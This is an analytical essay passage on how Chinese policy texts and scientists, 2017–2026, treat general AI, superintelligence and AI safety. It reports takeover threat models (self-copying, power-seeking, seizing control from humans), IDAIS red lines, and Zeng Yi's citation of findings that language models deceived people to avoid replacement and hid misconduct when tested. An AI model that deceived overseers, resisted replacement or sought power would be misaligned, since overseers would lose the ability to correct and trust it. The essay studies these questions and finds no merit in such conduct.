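These answers date from the early summer of 2021. ChatGPT appeared sixteen months after the survey closed, and AI systems have since proved open conjectures in mathematics and completed long software projects on their own, so the predicted dates are no longer a useful guide to what Chinese scientists expect. The ladder of animals is also outdated, because it is based on the assumption that a machine will match a fly before a rat and a rat before a person. A system that proves theorems may still be worse than a rat at finding its way through an unfamiliar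 building, so it does not fit at any single level.

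## State wording from 2017 to early 2025

From the national AI plan of 2017 to the start of 2025, the highest-ranking Chinese official texts mention very advanced AI only in a phrase or a sentence, usually with the term 通用人工智能 (general AI). The term strong AI (强人工智能) appears in an expert lecture and in newspaper articles, which discuss the subject at more length but carry much less authority.

### One line in the 2017 plan

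The State Council's plan uses 通用人工智能 once, in a box of research topics covering eight areas of basic theory. The entry for the first area, big-data intelligence, ends with 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, "data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI". The passage on big-data intelligence in the main text calls for breakthroughs in unsupervised learning and deep reasoning but does not mention general AI.

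通用人工智能 is usually read as either AGI or general-purpose AI, but this line could also mean "general mathematical models of AI", with 通用 describing the models. Elsewhere in the plan, 通用 describes chips, software, computing architectures and technical standards, always in its everyday sense. The same box includes "general" computing models of swarm intelligence (群体智能通用计算范式与模型). The drafters may just have wanted mathematics that would apply to every kind of AI. CSET and the Jamestown Foundation treat the line as evidence of official interest in AGI, whereas *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) describes it as a mention "in passing".

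A search of the plan for the other terms gives misleading results. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the search can match the end of one word and the start of the next:

| Characters searched for | Where they occur in the plan | What the phrase means |
|---|---|---|
| 强人工智能 (strong AI) | 加强人工智能网络安全技术研发 | strengthen research and development on AI cybersecurity |
| 强人工智能 (strong AI) | 增强人工智能原始创新能力 | increase the capacity for original innovation in AI |
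| 超级智能 (superintelligence) | 大规模超级智能计算支撑环境 | a support environment for large-scale AI supercomputing |

The plan never uses strong AI or superintelligence as a term, and neither form of super AI (超级人工智能 or 超人工智能) appears in it. A simple word count would find many false matches for strong AI in Chinese policy documents, because the same characters occur in phrases about "strengthening" AI.

The plan calls for machines that outdo people in particular ways, such as "superhuman perception" (超人感知). At its boldest, it calls for hybrid intelligence whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed the level of human intelligence" (接近或超过人类智能水平). But hybrid intelligence in the plan means people and machines working together, so this phrase describes a team that includes humans.

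English readers may also find a reference to human-like machines that is not in the Chinese. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) says that brain science has inspired "human-like intelligence", but the Chinese term is 类脑智能, "brain-like intelligence", which is Huang Tiejun's field. The same translation renders it as "brain-inspired intelligence" a few pages later.

The plan lists AI's risks as effects on jobs, law, social ethics, privacy and international relations. It directs officials to focus on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term, and to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). Only one phrase suggests machines turning against people. In a passage on international cooperation, the plan calls for research on 机器人异化, literally "robot alienation". In Marxist writing, 异化 is the process by which something people have made becomes a hostile power over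 them, but the word can also mean that a thing changes into something else. The plan doesn't explain the phrase, which could cover anything from robots that displace workers to robots that escape control.

In the plan, the State Council also calls for research on civil and criminal liability, and for clarification of 人工智能法律主体, the "legal subject" of AI, and its rights and duties. The term could mean either the people responsible for a machine or the machine itself. The criminal lawyers who argued over robot offenders were working on a question the State Council had raised, though it had not mentioned strong AI.

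Under the plan, China is to become a leading world centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. None of the plan's targets refers to how intelligent machines should become.

### What legislators heard in 2018

A year later, the legislature's standing committee, which works between the annual sessions, heard much more about general AI in a lecture by Tan Tieniu, then deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The lecture appeared in English in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018).

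Tan divided AI into two kinds. Specialised AI, "also known as weak AI", works in a single domain, has clear limits and can beat people on narrow tests. General AI, "also known as strong AI", works in many domains, as the human brain does when it sees, reasons, learns and plans. This defines strong AI by ability, as the popular scale does. Tan said specialised AI had made breakthroughs, while general AI was still in its starting phase and had a long way to go. Tan also said current systems had IQ but no EQ and were very weak at abstraction and reasoning.

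In the lecture, Tan called human-level AI the field's "grand ultimate goal" and described the move from specialised to general AI as an inevitable trend. This is hard to reconcile with what he told fellow scientists in the discussion published in 2022, that a system reproducing human intelligence as a whole was "neither possible nor necessary". Tan may have changed his mind, or he may have meant something less ambitious in 2018, since he also called general AI "multi-domain intelligence", which could describe software that does many jobs without matching a person.

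Tan also told legislators that foreigners were already working on general AI. He mentioned a 2016 US government research plan that stressed it, the ambitions of DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis, and a general AI laboratory at Microsoft with more than 100 scientists. He cited an Oxford report that put China's AI capabilities at about half those of the United States. But he did not recommend a race to general AI. He blamed several of the field's past slumps on unrealistic goals and warned that local governments and investors had rushed into AI after AlphaGo's victory. He wanted China to set its goals in stages and strengthen basic research.

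Tan's list of popular misconceptions about AI included the belief that robots would rule the world within 30 years and enslave humans, and the belief that AI had already reached the level of a five-year-old. He described an "angel camp" and a "devil camp" in the debate on AI. His example of the devil camp's concerns was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by 14 institutions including Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI. That report is about people who use AI to do harm, so accepting or rejecting it would not settle whether a machine might escape control. Tan did include loss of control over security in a list of possible social problems, and he asked whether AI systems should count as legal subjects, citing Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to the robot Sophia.

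Tan opened with a tribute to Xi's "important expositions" on AI and so presented the talk as consistent with policy, but the definitions and forecasts are his own, and a lecture of this kind does not commit anyone to them. It does show that senior legislators had heard general AI and strong AI treated as the same thing five years before the Politburo used the term "general AI".

### "More advanced" AI in 2019

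In June 2019 an expert committee under the science ministry issued eight national principles for the governance of AI. In the last, on agile governance (敏捷治理), the committee called for continued research into the potential risks of 未来更高级人工智能, "more advanced AI in the future".

BAAI's principles from a month earlier had made much the same request but named artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The national committee's phrase is a comparative with no upper limit, so it covers both a slightly better model a year later and a machine that surpasses all humans. This leaves unclear how far ahead the committee was looking. The committee was advisory and its principles had no legal force, but its tie to a ministry gave them higher standing than BAAI's.

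### The Politburo's sentence of April 2023

At the end of April 2023, the readout of the Party Politburo's quarterly meeting on the economy included the words 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险 (officials should attach importance to developing general AI, create an ecosystem for innovation and attach importance to guarding against risks). Jiang and Feng reported in *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* that no earlier Politburo statement had mentioned AGI.

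ChatGPT had appeared five months before the meeting, and Baidu, Alibaba, NetEase and SenseTime had all released their own services. Because the Politburo was reacting to an existing product at a meeting about growth, its members probably had large language models in mind, whatever they thought such models might become.

The readout doesn't specify the risks. That month the internet regulator had published draft rules that would require companies to submit generative AI for a security assessment before release. According to Jiang and Feng, the purpose was to keep out content that broke the rules on subversion, violence and pornography. Officials reading the Politburo's sentence would have thought first of chatbot output. The wording is broad enough to include loss of control, and Heide notes that Xi soon afterwards called for better governance of AI safety, but the sentence itself doesn't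 refer to loss of control.

A Politburo readout ranks far above an entry in a box of research topics. Its sentence is also easier to interpret than the line in the 2017 plan in one respect, because 通用 can only describe the AI, while in the plan it could also describe the mathematical models.

### "Also called strong AI"

People's Daily explained the term a couple of months later in an article titled 重视通用人工智能发展, which repeats the readout's first clause without its opening 要 ("should"). The passage Chan quotes divides AI into specialised AI, which completes a particular task with a particular set of algorithms, and general AI. It then states that 通用人工智能又称强人工智能 ("general AI is also called strong AI") and that general AI can learn from one case and apply the lesson to others, as a person does.

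The article gives the example of a system that takes in text, images and speech and combines them. When given a new task, the system quickly "thinks of" related things it has done, draws on what it knows and solves the problem creatively. The article puts "thinks of" (想到) in quotation marks, apparently to avoid Searle's claim that a machine can literally think, even though it uses his name for that claim.

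Chan reads the passage as evidence that the Politburo meant general-purpose AI. A sceptic makes the same argument in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an imagined debate with someone who believes China is racing to AGI. The sceptic says the article was about systems that can do multiple tasks, not AI that could outthink humans, and that it described general-purpose AI as being in its "early stages".

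The sceptic is right that the passage does not mention a machine that surpasses people. But its contrast with specialised AI is weaker evidence than Chan suggests, because English writers also define AGI by contrasting it with narrow AI. The passage's comparison with a person and its reference to creativity describe more than software with many functions. Zhou and Huang had also used 强人工智能 (strong AI) in 2018 for something much more ambitious than the tools of the day. It would have been odd for the newspaper to add "also called strong AI" if it wanted to tell readers that the Politburo meant only versatile software.

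The writer most likely didn't distinguish between the two. By mid-2023, chatbots could answer questions on almost any subject and some could interpret images, so a reader could take the description to mean either the newest models or something still to come. Tan had used the same two names in front of the legislature, and an article for general readers would naturally use the usual synonym.

The article has some weight because of when and where it appeared. ChinaTalk's sceptic points out that clarifications in Party and state media usually follow an important announcement. But the sceptic also calls the article an op-ed, which ranks below the editorials and commentator articles that express the leadership's views. The article is better evidence of how one writer in the Party's newspaper understood the Politburo than of what the Politburo meant.

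### Beijing city's measures

The Beijing city government gave the term its most practical meaning. Within weeks of the meeting it issued 北京市促进通用人工智能创新发展的若干措施, "Several measures to promote the innovative development of general AI in Beijing", and a plan for partnerships in the general AI industry. (Headlines that say "Beijing" for the Chinese government make it easy to mistake these for national policy.)

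Much of their content concerns the computing power and data that developers of large models need. Heide describes a partnership between Alibaba's cloud subsidiary and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center that would pool and subsidise computing power and give the city's model developers priority. The city also planned to draw on computers in Tianjin and Hebei, and one of the documents called the need for computing power "urgent" (紧迫). A data partnership began with nine members, and the city wanted a platform for trading data and a system for crowdsourcing data labelling.

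Chan observes that the city's measures would read much the same if they said "AI" instead of "general AI", and that they describe no radical change in society. The first point is true of the measures on computing power and data, because a company building an ordinary chatbot would need the same help.

In two items, the city looked further ahead. It wanted research on reasoning, on systems that act as agents and on alternative ways of building general AI, which suggests that somebody involved in the drafting did not consider existing models the final form of the technology. It also encouraged work on 人类意图对齐, "alignment with human intent", meaning methods for making a model do what people want. Western laboratories use such methods on current chatbots and also study them as a defence against more powerful systems. The worry that officials spelled out was again political. The documents list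 alignment alongside independent testing and security assessments for models with 社会动员能力, "social mobilisation capabilities", which could sway public opinion on a large scale.

Beijing's measures would support a firm fine-tuning a customer-service model. The city is also home to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose founder, Zhu Songchun, wants a machine with values of its own. Both projects are called 通用人工智能, so the term alone doesn't show which one an official means.

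The measures are municipal policy directed at the city's own departments. They show how one powerful local government implemented the Politburo's sentence through subsidies, but other cities were free to implement it differently.

### Loss of control in the 2024 framework

In September 2024, the national standards committee for cybersecurity published the AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架), which contains the fullest official description from this period of AI escaping control. The framework lists AI getting out of control in the future as an ethical risk. It states that, as AI develops rapidly, one cannot rule out that it will acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans.

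The clause uses neither "general AI" nor any of the three terms for machines that equal or surpass people, so a search for 超级智能 would miss it. It still describes most of what Zhao Tingyang, and Liu and colleagues in their 2021 article, feared.

The framework lists self-awareness alongside things an engineer could observe directly, such as a system copying itself to another server. It doesn't specify how likely any of these are or how capable a system would have to be.

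The document ranks well below a law or a State Council plan because it is guidance from a standards committee and creates no offences or penalties. But it put the loss of control to AI, which Tan had treated largely as a popular misconception in 2018, into a national body's text.

### Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng in PLA Daily

On 21 January 2025 the army's newspaper devoted a full page to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025). Rong and Hu work at the National Defense University, which trains China's most senior commanders. Hu Xiaofeng was a major general and the chief designer of the army's first large-scale computer wargaming system.

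The Chinese title, AGI带来的战争思考, uses the English letters, and the text spells out 通用人工智能 once before using only "AGI". The article's English translator takes this as a sign that Rong and Hu meant transformative AI rather than general-purpose software. The editor's note is better evidence, since it defines AGI as a higher level of intelligence that people consider equal to that of humans. But Rong and Hu first treat large language models as a foretaste of future AGI and later call them "a representative form of AGI". Using the English letters avoids the ambiguity of 通用 but doesn't specify how capable an AGI must be.

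#### The military argument

Rong and Hu think AGI will speed up science itself and give autonomous weapons an intelligence that makes them strong in attack and hard to defend against. They say the military must treat it as a priority in future operations. They reject the idea that AGI is merely an enabling (赋能) technology that makes existing weapons a bit smarter. Chinese economic policy uses 赋能 to describe what AI does to industry.

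Rong and Hu then ask whether AGI would make war rarer. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars start because each side misjudges the other's strength or will, so a machine that predicts well might prevent them. Rong and Hu accept that AGI would reduce miscalculation but expect it to increase the danger overall. Commanders might become overconfident, nobody has experience of using AGI, and its workings are opaque. And if attack has the advantage, the best defence is to strike first, and each side knows that the other has the same incentive. This last point is the strongest, because it applies even when both sides' forecasts are accurate.

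The article argues that AGI loses much of its power to deter if commanders don't let it decide when to fire, but that letting it do so means machines decide who lives and dies. It cites wargames in which language models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks" even from a neutral position. Like press reports, it wrongly credits these wargames to Cornell University. The researchers were at Stanford, Georgia Tech, Northeastern and elsewhere, and had posted their paper on a website that Cornell hosts.

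#### Losing control

Rong and Hu also ask whether people could supervise an AGI that surpassed them. They cite the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said he had never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one, and research teams that doubt humans could supervise what the translation calls "superintelligent AI". They leave the question open and say it deserves deep reflection.

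Yu Hai had dismissed Harari's prediction because it assumed conscious machines. Rong and Hu instead draw on Harari to argue that an AGI that mastered language could overturn human civilisation even if it never became conscious, because people would come to believe what it told them. In Harari's example, a computer does not need killer robots if it can get humans to pull the trigger.

Other parts of the article are closer to the Marxist philosophers. Rong and Hu hold that war depends on "human nature" (人性), which they consider very hard for any AI to reproduce fully. They also hold that AGI is fundamentally incapable of the practical side (实践性) of the science of war, much as Yuan Wei had said about machines and practice. Rong and Hu don't argue for the point about practice, and it fits badly with their forecast of autonomous weapons that fight faster and better than people.

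They advise embracing AGI boldly while staying cautious. They want AI "aligned" with human values and under human control, and they want the army to learn to work with AGI and guard against a surprise attack by an enemy using it. The article thus combines a warning about control with a reason to hurry, much as Jiang Xiaoyuan and Lin Longnian had done in 2017.

#### The editor's line and the article's standing

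In an afterword, the editor Ye Chaoyang describes AI as progressing from weak to strong, and also from specialised to general-purpose. Ye adds that people keep thinking they are 90% of the way there, then find they are hardly past the first 10%. People's Daily had used general AI and strong AI as two names for one thing, whereas Ye lists two changes. Perhaps Ye thought of strength and breadth as separate, which would be a useful distinction because a system can be strong but narrow, as AlphaGo was. But Chinese writers often use paired phrases, so the wording may only be stylistic, and one sentence is too little to tell.

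The article appeared on page 7, in a forum for military debate, under its authors' own names, so it does not set policy. But PLA Daily editors check what they print against the positions of the Party and the army, so the views were at least acceptable, and Hu's standing makes the piece semi-authoritative, as the RAND study uses the term. The translator goes further, saying that when Hu writes about AGI in this newspaper, "it is not futurism", but also found no visible follow-up. Army writing on AI in 2025 and 2026 turned to procurement, the use of DeepSeek's models and links with command systems.

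## Chinese scientists' warnings about superintelligence, 2023 to 2026

Officials mentioned very advanced AI in brief phrases, while several of China's best-known computer scientists signed long statements about it with foreign colleagues. Most came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of five meetings between October 2023 and April 2026. Two of the four conveners are Chinese. Andrew Yao (姚期智), a dean at Tsinghua University, won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The other two are Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

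### From Oxford to London

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. In a joint statement, which Tsinghua University published in Chinese and English, the signers warned that future AI might escape human control altogether and might threaten humanity's existence within decades. They asked governments to register models above a certain level of ability and to define red lines. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. They also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The Chinese signers included Zeng Yi, BAAI's founding chairman Zhang Hongjiang, and both conveners.

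In Beijing in March 2024, the group drew up the red lines. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- have the means to replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly approve and take part;
- act to increase its own power unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself;
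- be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

An inspector could look for everything on the scientists' list without deciding whether the machine had a mind. Six months later, China's cybersecurity standards committee included self-copying and power-seeking in its AI Safety Governance Framework, along with self-awareness, which the scientists had not listed. Self-copying and power-seeking were already common ideas in safety research, so the committee may not have taken them from the scientists.

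The Beijing signers included people who build AI, such as Zhang Peng, the head of the model developer Zhipu, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research. Huang Tiejun also signed, although he had argued in 2018 that nobody could halt the evolution of intelligence. A red line on self-improvement would require human permission for each step but would not halt that evolution. The next day the scientists met senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, according to IDAIS, which organised the event. Its account doesn't name the officials or mention any commitment.

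The Venice statement of September 2024 focused more on institutions. It called for states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, and for developers of the most capable models to make a "safety case" before release, meaning a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the design was safe. It also called for research on verification, so that one country could check another's claims through independent audits or mechanisms built into AI chips. This last proposal matters most for relations between China and the United States, since neither is likely to hold back based only on the other's promises.

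The statement signed in Shanghai in July 2025 was about deception by AI systems. The signers wrote that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' efforts to control them. Yao had said much the same a month earlier. IDAIS's published list of signers includes Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Zeng signed the first three statements but is not on the Shanghai list.

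The London meeting of April 2026 dealt mainly with people who misuse AI. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full text in both languages. The signers predicted that within a year people with minimal resources would have some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have, and that biological misuse would follow. They wanted a legal compact, not just voluntary promises, to require testing and delayed release for models above an agreed level of hacking ability. They mentioned loss of control near the end, as one of the broader risks ahead.

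### The wording in two languages

The word "superintelligence" does not occur in the Oxford, Beijing, Venice or London statements. The English text of the Beijing statement has "AGI" once, in a call for institutions to govern its development. For the rest, the signers used phrases such as these:

| Statement | English | Chinese | Literal sense of the Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | frontier AI systems | 前沿人工智能系统 | frontier AI systems |
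| Oxford, 2023 | advanced AI systems | 前沿人工智能系统 | frontier AI systems |
| Venice, 2024 | such advanced intelligence | 高级智能 | high-level intelligence |
| Venice, 2024 | AI meets and surpasses human intelligence | 人工智能可以达到甚至超越人类智能 | AI can reach or even surpass human intelligence |
| London, 2026 | increasingly autonomous AI systems | 日益自主的人工智能系统 | increasingly autonomous AI systems |

The Venice signers clearly had superintelligence in mind, since they began with AI that surpasses human intelligence. They then called it 高级智能 ("advanced intelligence"), which uses the same vague adjective as the "more advanced AI" (更高级人工智能) in the 2019 principles of the science ministry's expert committee. The English texts also avoid the word "superintelligence", and the foreign signers did not have to worry about Chinese censors, so Chinese caution alone does not explain the choice. People who want many signatures,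 or who want officials to read what they write, have ordinary reasons to avoid a term associated with science fiction.

The translators softened some passages. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) also prints the Venice statement in both languages. In the English version, many experts believe that AI of this kind will arrive "imminently", while in the Chinese they believe only that it will come sooner (更快) than the coming decades. Other differences look like mistakes. The English text from London has trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Nobody had a political motive to make the money ten times smaller and the deaths ten times greater, so the change to "sooner" may not have had one either.

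### The Statement on Superintelligence

Some of the same scientists used the word "superintelligence" openly in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, launched a petition about it. RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025) carried a news agency report of the launch on 22 October. The petition has since passed 71,000 signatures.

The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The organisers' press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower threshold of "most cognitive tasks". This might include a machine that beat everyone at mathematics, law and programming but learned a new card game more slowly than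 a child. Neither definition refers to consciousness.

The signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. They don't say who would judge whether these conditions had been met, or which country's public must agree. If one government could lift the ban after polling only its own citizens, the ban would do little to reassure other governments. The institute's poll covered only Americans, 64% of whom thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable.

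Yao and Zhang Yaqin both signed the foreign petition for a ban, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. Zhang also co-wrote a People's Daily article that year, so supporting the petition was evidently compatible with writing for the Party's main newspaper. A few months earlier, in Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Yao had pointed to experts who expect AI to become smarter than people, and so hard to control, once AGI arrives. He also thought people everywhere could live better if they governed AI safely. His position is close to that of many participants in the 2021 survey, who both wanted and feared strong AI.

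The usual Chinese for "prohibition" is 禁止, but Peng Fei of People's Daily described the petition as a call to 暂缓研发 ("put off" research and development for the time being). When China Daily ran excerpts of Peng's interview with Zeng in English, its editor wrote of a temporary "prohibition", in quotation marks. Both versions suggest that the delay will end, but the petition's ban would be permanent if scientists never agreed that superintelligence was safe.

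The Chinese wording, 暂缓 ("postpone"), is milder than the original, but it isn't unusual. The Hong Kong headline described the signers as urging caution, although according to the report below it, they wanted development to end. Russell, who signed, said the statement was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. An editor at People's Daily who shared Russell's view could have chosen 暂缓 for that reason.

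### Zeng Yi from 2023 to 2025

Zeng warned publicly about AI well before the petition. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. When Shen (2023) asked him about the letter for the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报, Zeng replied that companies were rushing into large models while few people talked about how to prevent the risks. He thought a six-month pause would be better than nothing but too short, and that AI might be a more urgent challenge than climate change.

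That July, Zeng told the UN Security Council that existing models "cannot be trusted as responsible agents that can help humans to make decisions", according to the encyclopedia article *Yi Zeng (AI researcher)*. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes more of the speech, in which Zeng saw a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. In the long term, he said, people had not given superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and finding one might take decades. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, compiled the memo to show that China would cooperate, so it collects the most alarmed remarks. The quotations still come from public speeches and interviews.

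In a March 2024 interview, Zeng said that AGI or superintelligence would see people as people see ants. The comparison suits his purpose because people rarely hate ants. They pour concrete over a nest because they want a car park, and the ants can offer them nothing that would change their minds. Zeng treated AGI and superintelligence alike in this interview, but two years later he distinguished between them and called AGI a tool.

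By then Zeng also wanted something better than restrictions. His slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, contrast passively preventing risk with actively improving the "symbiosis" of humans and AI. Red lines prohibit certain actions, but a machine that can evolve by itself might learn to use human limitations to reach its goals. Zeng therefore wants people and machines to live together on terms that suit both. *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Xia, makes a similar case for replacing value alignment, which fits the machine to human values, with "value symbiosis" (价值共生), based on the principles of mutual benefit and mutual recognition.

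Mutual benefit makes sense only if the machine has interests. This programme therefore relies on the idea that future AI will be something like a living creature, which Zeng stated explicitly in People's Daily.

### The People's Daily interview

The People's Daily interview appeared on page 7 on 9 January 2026, a month before the English excerpts. The headline question is why the whole world is paying attention to 超级人工智能 (super AI). Peng and Zeng use that term throughout, so a search of the newspaper for 超级智能 would miss the interview. The translator chose "superintelligence" for the English version.

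Peng began by observing that people were full of enthusiasm about general AI but had many misgivings about super AI. Zeng answered that general AI is a tool and super AI is 接近生命的存在, "an existence close to life". He then cited findings, omitted from the English excerpts, that mainstream language models would deceive people to preserve themselves when they faced replacement, and would hide misconduct when they realised they were being tested. Zeng asked what people should expect of super AI if general AI already behaves like this.

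This is his best evidence, but it fits poorly with his definitions. The models in those experiments belong to the class he has just called tools, and by his own account they schemed without being close to life.

Peng also put the most common objection to Zeng. Earlier technological revolutions had disrupted society, but people had improved the technology, learned to govern it and ended up better off, so Peng asked why super AI should be different. Zeng answered that no earlier tool had been able to think independently and surpass human intelligence, and that the effects of super AI would extend beyond jobs, privacy and education. He said that if its goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could magnify the difference into a catastrophe, and that it could learn from the great deal of bad human behaviour recorded on the internet.

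Zeng's reply is effective against optimists who expect society to learn from its mistakes, because a society has to survive its mistakes to learn from them. But it doesn't show that a slight difference in goals would usually be disastrous. People raise children whose values differ from theirs, usually with nothing worse than arguments. Zeng would also have to claim that one system, or a few, will be so much more powerful than everyone else that nobody can correct them.

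On policy he was more conventional. He said safety should be the "first principle" of super AI, built into a model like a gene that nobody can delete, and that countries should avoid an arms race and create an effective international body. He praised China's Global AI Governance Initiative and used the set phrase on development and security, 统筹发展和安全. In the Chinese text, the duty to prevent reckless development of super AI falls especially on "developed countries" with advanced technology, a group to which China officially does not belong. In the English excerpts in China Daily, it falls on countries with advanced AI technologies, which would include China. Peng had likewise accused "some developed countries" of pressing the accelerator to the floor, months after Alibaba had made super AI its goal.

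### Whether superintelligence has to be conscious

In the full Chinese interview, Zeng first says that super AI will develop a consciousness of its own because it is close to life, but later says only that it may be self-aware. He gives no further argument that it would be conscious. If consciousness is part of the definition of super AI, his advice would not apply to a machine that outperformed everyone at everything without feeling anything, although the petition he was discussing would still prohibit it.

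His account of the danger doesn't depend on machines being conscious either. A slight error in a goal is enough when great ability magnifies it. In his slides he even asks what people should do about machines that seem intelligent but aren't, and that may be very risky.

China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026) excerpts an interview with a more sceptical engineer, Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Wu describes large models as statistical systems that produce the most probable output and have no genuine perception, but he still wants humans to keep control of AI agents. Wu and Zeng disagree about what AI is or may become, but both want safeguards, so officials could act on the warning without taking a side on consciousness.

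Consciousness does matter to Zeng's remedy, which relies on empathy. Empathy could mean accurately predicting what people feel, which requires only ability and which con artists also do well, or it could mean caring what they feel. If caring requires consciousness, Zeng's remedy works only for conscious machines, and an unconscious superintelligence would be harder to make safe.

### Whether a machine's own morality would be safer

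Zeng's case against relying on present methods is stronger. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. He expects this to fail for super AI, though he doesn't say why in the interview. A plausible reason is that people can only reward what they can judge. If a super AI proposed a redesign of the power grid that no engineer could follow, the raters would be rewarding it for sounding convincing. Their job is even harder if a model behaves well only in tests, a problem that had worried Liu and colleagues in 2021.

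He concludes that it would be safer if the machine developed moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself. This view has some merit, because no list of rules covers every situation and somebody who cares about others can fill the gaps, while a person who is honest only because of cameras will steal when the cameras break down.

But several of Zeng's own points weaken his argument. A machine that hides misconduct from its testers could also pretend to be kind, so its makers could check its morality no better than its obedience. It could also learn from the bad behaviour stored on the internet while it worked out its values. People have moral intuition, empathy and altruism, yet they pave over ants. If superintelligence stands to us as we stand to ants, giving it a morality like ours may not help.

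A super AI with sincere morals could also cause harm. If it developed real compassion for every creature that can suffer, it might decide that livestock farming had to stop immediately, regardless of what people thought or what they would eat instead. It would be acting well by its own standards. Zhao Tingyang had feared an AI that acquired human values, whereas this danger would come from an AI that took one of those values further than people do.

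Zeng wrote of not relying *merely* (单纯) on rules from outside, so he would keep some, and he wants safety to be a part of the model that it cannot violate. He doesn't say which should take priority if the machine's conscience and this built-in rule disagree. Giving priority to the rule would mean that people still rely on it, while giving priority to conscience would let the machine violate it.

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft takes the opposite view in Business & Finance's *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2026), though he does not discuss Zeng. He wants people to stay unequivocally in control and not to build, under any circumstances, systems that can endlessly improve themselves and adapt their own purposes. That would include a machine that worked out its own morality. If Zeng's premises are right, a self-aware superintelligence would form its own purposes whatever its makers wanted,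 so Suleyman's advice comes too late. That is a reason not to build one, and only people who intend to build one anyway have to choose between controlling it and letting it develop a conscience.

Other Chinese scholars have compared a wider range of options. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, finds a solid logical basis for superalignment, the attempt to align systems more intelligent than their makers. Yang reports that many consider Bengio's alternative, a "scientist AI" that explains and predicts but pursues no goals, too idealistic. Bengio's proposal differs sharply from Zeng's moral agent.

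In April 2026, on a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders, Zeng said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to rule out catastrophe, and no practical way to do so. This is the most defensible of his positions. In it, he treats self-developed morality as a hope for research, and he fairly describes why the petition's first condition remains unmet.

### What their posts imply about official backing

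These signatories belong to China's scientific and political establishment. Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and he directs a Beijing laboratory with "superalignment" in its name. SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025) also lists him as a board member of the national governance committee for new-generation AI and as an expert on the UN's advisory body. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, both signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements.

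Such posts show that the state trusts these people with public money and asks for their advice, but not that it accepts the advice. Zeng is an unusually clear example. He led the team behind BAAI's 2019 principles, which mentioned superintelligence, yet a month later the national committee on whose board he sits left the word out of its own principles.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), founded in February 2025, is a similar case. Yao, Xue and Zeng are among its leaders, and it represents China alongside foreign AI safety institutes. But in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) credit the scientists with building it and say it faces substantial challenges at home. If China's leadership had already been persuaded, the scientists would have had less need to build it themselves.

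Some of the advice reaches senior officials. The scientists met with them after the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues, and Geoffrey Hinton discussed AI safety with officials privately in July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The same newsletter reports that Zheng Nanning warned at the World AI Conference that month that AI which repeatedly improved itself might escape human control. Zheng had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, though he may have told the leaders something quite different. Still, someone in the leadership had probably heard the argument by the summer of 2025.

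## Superintelligence as a company goal and a philosophical subject, 2025 and 2026

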